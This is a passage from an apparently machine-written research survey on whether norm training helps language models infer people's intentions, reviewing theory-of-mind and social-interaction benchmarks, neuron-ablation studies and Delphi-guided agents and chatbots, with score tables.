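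In the mumbling example, understanding the person's intention helps explain the norm. Mumbling is tolerable because the person is probably trying to say something without bothering anyone, and a model that misses this purpose can get the norm wrong. Norm training is based on the reverse assumption, that knowing norms will help a model work out the purpose.

Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29, for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to 0.60, for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If one model rated a behaviour too high, another usually did too, but far from always. Perhaps 0.1 of the correlation comes from chance variation in the human averages, because every model's errors are measured against the same averages. The ten scenarios can't show how similar the models' errors are in general, because they were chosen from one model's failures.

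Shared errors limit what a tester can learn by checking one general model against another. Two models may both rate mumbling at the movies as very rude, and both be wrong. Norm training might be more useful for correcting these shared errors than for teaching a general model 290,000 acts, most of which it would judge correctly anyway. A builder could collect human judgements on the cases that several models get wrong and train on those. The judgements should also come from people in other countries, since Strimling and colleagues' participants were all American and their results don't show whether the models can predict, for example, how people in India regard eating with the left hand.

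### Beliefs and intentions, from GPT-3 to GPT-5

Understanding intentions requires inferring what people think and want as well as knowing what is acceptable, and general models used to be bad at such inferences. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022) found that GPT-3, given solved examples, scored about 55% on Social IQa and about 60% on the belief questions in ToMi, a set of stories similar to the Sally-Anne false-belief test. The paper challenged the idea that making models larger would be enough to solve the problem.

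Those results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3's much lower score on Social IQa is not directly comparable with UNICORN's 83.2%, because UNICORN had trained on Social IQa's own training questions and GPT-3 had seen only a few examples. GPT-3's result on DeSIQ had the same weakness.

By 2026, general models solved the classic stories almost perfectly. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude, running Claude both with and without written reasoning before its answer. All got full marks on the basic Sally-Anne stories. On the harder version, about what one character thinks another believes, only Grok-3-mini made a mistake.

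The study also used Strange Stories, a 1994 psychological test that relates more closely to intentions. Each story contains a remark or action that is misleading if taken at face value, and the model has to explain it. Every model got full marks on lies, pretence, jokes, white lies and misunderstandings. Only GPT-5 also got full marks on both sarcasm and double bluffs.

In one of the sarcasm stories, a boy is cleaning the kitchen when a bag of flour falls out of a cupboard and bursts. His father comes in and says how clean everything is. Grok-3-mini and Claude with reasoning both considered sarcasm but decided that the father had not yet noticed the flour. That is possible but unlikely, because a kitchen covered in flour would be hard to miss.

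High scores on famous tests may come from memory, so the researchers wrote 14 new questions based on small changes that had defeated GPT-3. These are the shares of the available marks that each model earned:

| Model | Marks on the altered stories |
|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 68% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 64% |
| Grok-3-mini | 64% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 50% |

Reasoning helped Claude considerably. Without it, Claude answered that a man who had just put toys into a shoe box labelled as containing shoes would believe the label. When the researchers asked why, Claude corrected itself, and they gave it half marks. They take this as support for their view that reasoning mainly makes models more reliable.

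Nearly all of the remaining errors came from four questions in which the character can see where the object is. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves the room, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu comes back, the flower is in plain view. Claude, with reasoning, described the story as a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. It seems to have applied the usual solution for that task to a story that only resembled it.

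The study suggests that these questions are hard because they require picturing the room, but it did not test people on them. Hu and colleagues point out that people also do worse on some altered stories. With 14 questions, the differences between the top four models mean very little.

Older results from other researchers, cited in the study, show how an average can hide this habit. On a reworded version of ToMi, OpenAI's o1-preview was right about characters with false beliefs 100% of the time, but about characters with true beliefs only 36% of the time. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 38.5% on false beliefs and 80.5% on true ones. A model that expects every character to be mistaken will do very well on a test made only of false beliefs.

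The same results separate questions about what a character believes from those about what the character wants. The questions come from MMToM-QA, a set of stories about people at home.

| Model | Questions about beliefs (%) | Questions about goals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.5 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.5 | 24.5 |
| o1, medium effort | 94.1 | 60.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 97.1 | 44.9 |

Every model did much worse on the questions about goals. These questions measure whether a model can work out a goal from someone's movements. The researchers had replaced the names of objects and places with letters because some of the original stories broke with common sense. Knowing what people normally keep in a fridge therefore doesn't help, because the story calls the fridge "B". So the results can't show that general models need norm training to understand what people want. Newer models may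 also be better at working out goals this way.

### Social Arena

Most of these tests have one right answer, but social situations usually allow several reasonable responses. In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people compare how 15 general models responded to 5,702 social situations. In one, Alex's company has just raised money, while Alex's old colleague Jamie is working weekends in a department that keeps losing staff. The two meet for coffee, and each model must write Alex's next line. The model first infers in writing what the characters feel, want, intend, notice, know and believe, and whether anyone is speaking non-literally.

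At least three annotators compared each pair of responses without knowing which models had written them. Their majority votes determined each model's Elo rating. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a player gains more for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the comparisons between them.

GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and Doubao-Seed-1.8 were rated highest, with similar scores, and the smaller models were rated lowest, but size didn't fully explain the ranking. Qwen3.5-397B performs about as well as Qwen3-Max on tests of science, programming and similar skills, but was rated well below it here. Wang and colleagues conclude that social intelligence doesn't automatically come with better problem-solving. This supports part of the case for teaching it directly, although it doesn't show that norms are what the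 weaker models lack.

Annotators also had to explain their votes. Six of the ten most common topics in their comments were about what the model did, such as failing to calm a conflict or settle a matter, and most comments on those topics were negative. Wang and colleagues infer that models are better at understanding people than at acting. Their evidence is suggestive at best, because annotators may find a clumsy reply easier to criticise than a mistaken belief.

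The ranking is a limited guide to this question because none of the 15 models was a norm-trained version of another. There were also no human-written replies for comparison, so the ratings show which general model people preferred, not how good any of them was. Wang and colleagues work at Alibaba, which also makes Qwen, and a Qwen model wrote the situations. Anonymous voting guards against deliberate favouritism, but Qwen models may still do better on situations written in a familiar style.

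Their check on automatic scoring used 152 pairs of responses. For each pair, a judge decided whether the first was better, the second was better, both were good or both were poor. Individual people matched the experts' verdict 83.6% of the time, while GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max matched it between 42.8% and 44.7% of the time. People should therefore score the explanations when a tester asks a norm-trained model and a general model to explain someone's motives in their own words.

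### Rules for a fair comparison

A norm-trained model and a general one should receive the same inputs. If one gets only a transcript, the other should not also get sound or video. The order of the answer options should vary too. Guo and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 tended to choose the first option when it was given the options without the question. If the order is fixed, such a bias could unfairly raise or lower a model's score.

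Both models should also see the same solved examples, used in the same way. A tester can put 30 examples in both prompts or fine-tune both models on the same 1,000 questions, but should not compare a model fine-tuned on examples with one that has seen none. If the general model can't be fine-tuned, the tester must also test the small model without norm training. On DeSIQ, this comparison showed that most of the norm-trained model's lead over GPT-3 did not come from norm training.

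The models must also be scored the same way. On the same type of item, Norm Bank gives the same model an advantage of 30.5 points when a program compares classes, but 7.3 points when people read the answers. Testers should choose one scoring method in advance and report the score for always giving the most common answer. If people also take the test, they need the same instructions as the models.

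The general model should be current, and the report should give its exact version and the date of the test. Arguments for norm training still often cite GPT-3's scores, but that model dates from 2020. Newer models may have been trained on the test material, because *Social Chemistry 101*, Social IQa and many theory-of-mind stories have been public for years. Newly written questions are the best protection against this.

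Finally, a tester can give a general model norms in the prompt, without any training. The tester can add a sentence to the blender story saying that residents expect quiet before seven, then ask again how likely the woman is to have a pressing reason. If the answer improves, the model lacked the norm or had failed to apply it, and stating the norm in the prompt may be enough. If the answer stays wrong, the model probably has trouble reasoning from the norm to the motive, and training on more judgements like those in Norm Bank is unlikely to help. The strongest evidence for norm training would be a current open model that still gains from it after the tester has tried adding the norm to the prompt.

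## Testing social understanding in conversation

A model can work out why a person is doing something and still respond badly. Suppose a woman runs her blender at five in the morning because her jaw is wired shut. A neighbour may guess the reason and still embarrass her by asking about it on the stairs. A model may also choose words that she will take badly, or it may not use what it has worked out at all. Asking the model only about her motive would not reveal either mistake, so a tester has to score understanding and action separately in the same situation.

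### Knowing something and failing to use it

*SimpleToM*, the test with Mary and the mouldy crisps, gave early evidence of this gap. Gu and colleagues built it from 1,147 stories in which someone doesn't know something for an ordinary reason, such as a sealed packet, a locked phone or a seller who hides a fault. The stories never state what the person knows. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would score 50%.

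| Model | What the person knows | What they will do | Whether that was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

Newer models don't always do better. GPT-5 came out about a year after o1-preview but scored almost 20 points lower on both of the harder questions. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

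Reminders help show where models fail. When Gu and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own answer about what the person knows into the prompt, its score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on actions and from 24.9% to 84.1% on reasonableness. The model could already work out what the person knew but had failed to apply it to these questions. GPT-4o reached only 42.2% on reasonableness with the same kind of reminder, so it must have had another difficulty as well.

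Telling models to think step by step helped less. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger and predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. But the neighbour cannot know about the snake, and would probably offer to help carry the box.

### Reading the other person, then replying

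SI-Bench tests whether models can also use their understanding to write a good reply. Huang and colleagues collected 2,221 real conversations from a Chinese social app, each ending with a message hard to answer. The sender may have hinted at something, suddenly become distant or demanded proof of commitment. The model has to write the recipient's reply.

For 312 of these conversations, eight models and one human expert first analyzed the other person's motivation, its cause and the person's emotional attitude, then stated their own aim and strategy. Each wrote one reply following this analysis and another without it. Three graduate students scored every part 0, 5 or 10, without knowing which reply was which, and the researchers averaged their scores. A correct but shallow analysis scored 5, as did an appropriate but passive reply. To score 10, a reply also had to take the lead.

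| | Other person's motivation | Own strategy | Reply after analysis | Direct reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.04 | 6.99 | 5.73 | 5.94 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 7.62 | 6.80 | 5.32 | 5.28 |
| GPT-4o | 5.63 | 7.06 | 5.07 | 4.54 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro Character | 2.63 | 6.25 | 4.63 | 5.00 |
| Human expert | 5.68 | 7.11 | 6.13 | 6.40 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus were the best at identifying motives, yet both scored slightly below the expert on strategy. Doubao 1.5 Pro Character was by far the worst at identifying motives but wrote better direct replies than GPT-4o. The correlation between scores for identifying motives and for direct replies is about 0.57, but with only eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from zero to very strong.

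Analysing the message first usually made the reply worse. In blind comparisons, annotators preferred the direct reply more often than not for every model and for the human expert. One model planned to "shift the topic" and did so so literally that it sounded awkward, while its direct reply moved the conversation along naturally. The average scores are less clear, since three of the eight models scored higher after the analysis.

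A further experiment suggests why an analysis can make replies worse. Leaving out the part about motivation raised the reply score of Doubao 1.5 Pro from 4.32 to 5.91, but lowered that of Qwen-2.5-Max from 5.23 to 3.41. Doubao had usually got the motive wrong, and these wrong guesses may have worsened its replies. Norm training could have the same effect if it makes a model quicker to assume that people are being rude.

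The scoring also reserved a 10 for replies that showed the writer's "social value and personal charisma", a standard that suits an app where people are trying to impress each other. A kind reply that gave the other person some space might earn only a 5.

In *Social Arena*, where people compared models' replies, Wang and colleagues found that models' ranking in romantic situations or friendships poorly predicted their ranking in conflicts, so a tester should use several kinds of conversation. Both tests also score only one reply at a time, so they can't show whether a model achieves its goal over a whole conversation.

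### Reaching a goal over several steps

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SocialEval*, tested this with 153 branching scripts written by hired screenwriters. The model plays the main character, such as a student trying to escape bullying. At each turning point it chooses between about two things to say, and its choice determines the next episode. The average script has nine or ten plot lines, of which only one or two reach the character's goal. In a separate set of 2,493 questions, the model identifies which line in a scene shows a particular skill, such as persuasion.

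DeepSeek-R1 did best of the 19 models on the Chinese scripts. The table compares it with the average of 20 graduate students, each of whom played only 14 scripts.

| Measure | People (%) | DeepSeek-R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising skills | 80.2 | 77.6 |
| Reaching the goal, all scripts | 61.8 | 47.1 |
| Reaching the goal by helping, cooperating or negotiating | 64.9 | 54.3 |
| Reaching the goal by competing | 55.0 | 32.2 |
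| Reaching the goal through manipulation or conflict | 51.3 | 28.0 |

The gap is 2.6 points for recognising skills and 14.7 points for reaching goals. This is weaker evidence than it looks that models act less well than they understand, because small differences add up over a script. A script has about 5.5 turning points on average. If every choice had to be right, people would need to choose correctly about 92% of the time to reach the goal in 61.8% of scripts (0.916^5.5 ≈ 0.62). DeepSeek-R1 would need to choose correctly about 87% of the time. A difference of around five points per choice could therefore explain the whole gap in reaching goals.

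Models may also understand which choice would work but decline to make it. Chen and colleagues labelled every option as positive, neutral or negative behaviour, and found that models preferred positive options even when these led to failure, while people were more willing to adapt. A model that refuses to deceive a rival loses points even if it knows the deception would succeed.

Norm training could strengthen this preference, because it teaches a model which acts people approve of. A norm-trained copy might then achieve fewer goals than a plain copy while understanding people just as well. A tester can separate understanding from preference by asking each copy which option would achieve the goal before asking which one it would choose.

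The fixed options are a fair but imperfect substitute for free conversation. When several models wrote the next line themselves, their line resembled one of the options in 67% of cases in Chinese and 60% in English.

### Who will object, and how

People decide whether to break a norm partly by thinking about what will happen if they do. The woman with the blender may expect her neighbours to knock on the door, gossip about her or do nothing. Second-order norms, or metanorms, are shared expectations about who responds to a broken norm and how. They are much more relevant to predicting behaviour than judgements of right and wrong are.

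The earlier arithmetic about the blender shows why. It assumed that at five in the morning only one in a hundred residents without a pressing reason would go ahead, which made the chance of a pressing reason 0.85. Suppose that in another building nobody ever complains, so one in ten of these residents goes ahead. The chance is then

0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.36.

Using the blender is equally rude in both buildings, so a model that has learned only that it is rude would draw the same conclusion in each. A model that overestimates how strictly people enforce norms would also overestimate the probability that the woman has a pressing reason.

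Current models seem to overestimate this. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked 871 people about 450 situations from *Social Chemistry 101*, such as a man wearing his brother's underwear. The questions covered how the person in the situation would feel, how others would feel, and what others would do and should do. The answers depended heavily on how well the others knew that person.

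| Expected response | Family and close friends | Acquaintances and coworkers | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 22% | 38% | 60% |
| Confront him | 35% | 12.5% | 8% |

Rai and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the same questions. The models predicted too much gossip and confrontation and too little inaction. They were least accurate about strangers, whom people mostly expect to do nothing. The paper gives two different averages for accuracy on close friends and family, but accuracy falls with social distance whichever average is used.

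GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated how wrong the acts were much as people did, but predicted too much punishment. Judging acts as people do was therefore not enough to predict how people react. The usual norm training may not teach models to predict reactions either, since Norm Bank records whether an act is acceptable but not who would object to it.

The models also underestimated the shame and guilt behind people's reactions. These made up about 19% of the emotions that people expected in the man's family and close friends, but only 4% to 11% of those that the models predicted. A model that predicts only anger will have trouble explaining why a brother who feels ashamed may apologise on the man's behalf or quietly put things right.

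The study measured people's expectations rather than actual behaviour. People tend to overestimate how harshly others will react, so the models may be even further from real behaviour than they appear. The situations are American, some had only three raters, and the raters agreed only moderately. Norm Bank uses the same collection of situations, so testing a norm-trained model this way would require writing new situations or removing these from its training data.

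### Does understanding minds share machinery with understanding hints?

Norm training is more likely to improve conversation if models use the same internal parts for different social tasks. One such task is understanding indirect speech, such as irony, hints and polite refusals, where people mean something other than what they say. This was difficult for models in SI-Bench, where they analysed open challenges better than euphemism, sarcasm or vagueness.

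*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) examines whether language models use some of the same internal parts for theory of mind and for understanding indirect speech. The researchers first tested 48 models on 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets about indirect speech. Scores on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.68. General ability could explain this, since better models do better at most things. But a model's theory-of-mind score predicted its understanding of indirect speech better than its score on general language tests did, even after the researchers allowed for the model's size and whether it had been fine-tuned.

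They then looked inside 20 of the models:

1. They used pairs of similar stories, only one of which involves a mind. In one, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them while he is out. In the other, a printed bus timetable is out of date.
2. They recorded the activity of the model's units, the individual numbers that each layer passes on, and picked those that differed most between the two kinds of story. They chose at most 1% of all units.
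3. They set these units to zero and tested the model again.
4. As a control, they switched off the same number of units that had responded least to the difference.

Switching off the selected units lowered scores on theory of mind and indirect speech slightly more than the control did. On the scale of the researchers' statistical analysis, theory of mind scores fell by 0.25, which was 0.06 more than in the control, and indirect speech scores fell by 0.30, which was 0.07 more. Most of the drop may therefore have come from disabling any units at all.

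If the selected units were specifically social, switching them off should have hurt the models' understanding of indirect speech more than their grammar and other general language skills, but the difference was too uncertain to confirm this. The models also got worse at keeping track of objects in a story, a skill both social tasks may require. Switching off the units picked out by stories about irony and deceit, which should have been the most relevant, did not have the expected effect. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right.

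In *SocialEval*, Chen and colleagues found separate regions for different social skills in two Llama models. This seems to support the opposite conclusion, but some separation was guaranteed because they removed the units that two skills shared before mapping the regions for each.

Neither study looked for units that respond to norms. A tester could look for them in a norm-trained copy by comparing how units respond to stories in which someone breaks a norm and stories in which nobody does. If switching off these units made the copy worse at inferring motives, and switching off control units did not, that would be direct evidence that the copy uses norms to understand people.

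### Delphi inside agents and chatbots

Two projects have used Delphi or a similar model to guide another system's actions. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used Delphi to train an agent to play text adventure games. These games often reward bad behaviour, such as breaking into a house and stealing what is inside.

Delphi was too large to consult at every move, so the team used it in advance. They trained a small model to suggest moves, using transcripts of other games, and gave each example a weight of

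1 − Delphi's probability that the move is bad.

The small model therefore learned little from moves that Delphi rated as bad and rarely suggested similar ones. The agent then learned which of the suggested moves earned points. The table gives averages over 25 games.

| Agent | Harm score | Share of the game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No norm training | 2.35 | 3.48% |
| Guided by a smaller model trained on ETHICS | 1.48 | 3.39% |
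| Guided by Delphi | 1.26 | 3.76% |
| Guided by Delphi with its ratings reversed | 2.20 | 3.49% |

Reversing Delphi's ratings raised the harm score by three-quarters, so the ratings mattered. The paper's headline result is a 25% reduction in harm per unit of progress in the game, compared with the best earlier agent. The harm score itself fell by 15%. Progress was 4% higher than the next best agent's, a difference of only 0.14% of a game.

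The agent did not need to understand other characters to do any of this. If it never considers burgling a house, for example, it doesn't need to know what the owner wants. The team measured harmful acts and points, but did not test whether the agent could predict how other characters would behave.

*ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022) applied norms to chatbots, which at the time tended to agree with almost anything. When a user wrote that they had seen someone overdose and told nobody, GPT-3 condoned their silence. The team collected 58,000 conversations in which GPT-3 generated troubling remarks and crowd workers replied constructively, guided by rules such as "You should look out for others."

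They also trained a model called Canary to decide whether a remark needs caution and to write a suitable rule. One version, a T5-large model with prior training on Norm Bank, classified 77.1% of the test conversations correctly, compared with 73.4% for plain T5-large. The researchers label this version "Delphi", but it is much smaller than Delphi itself.

This is one of the few conversation tests that compare a norm-trained model with the same model without norm training, and the norm-trained model did better. But many of the opening remarks came from *Social Chemistry 101*, ETHICS and Social Bias Frames, which all contributed to Norm Bank, so the norm-trained model may have seen some of them in training. Prior training on *Social Chemistry 101* alone gave 73.1%, no better than T5-large without norm training.

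When Kim and colleagues added Canary's rules to GPT-3's prompt, people preferred the new replies two to three times as often as the old ones, both overall and for encouraging considerate behaviour. The researchers didn't test whether GPT-3 understood why the user had kept quiet about the overdose, perhaps out of fear of the police. Its replies could improve without that understanding, because the same rule applies whatever the user's reason.

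A tester can separate better manners from better understanding by giving each copy of a model some extra help. Both copies reply to the same messages twice, once unaided and once after reading a correct account of the other person's motive. These invented scores out of 10 show two possible results:

| Copy | Unaided | With the motive explained |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Norm-trained, better manners | 6.0 | 7.5 |
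| Norm-trained, better understanding | 6.0 | 6.5 |

Without the explanation, both norm-trained copies score one point higher than the plain copy. The copy with better manners gains as much from the explanation as the plain copy does, so it was no better at working out the motive for itself. The copy with better understanding gains much less because it had already worked out most of what the explanation contains. A copy that ignores explanations would also gain little, so the tester should include some false ones and check that they make the copy's replies worse.
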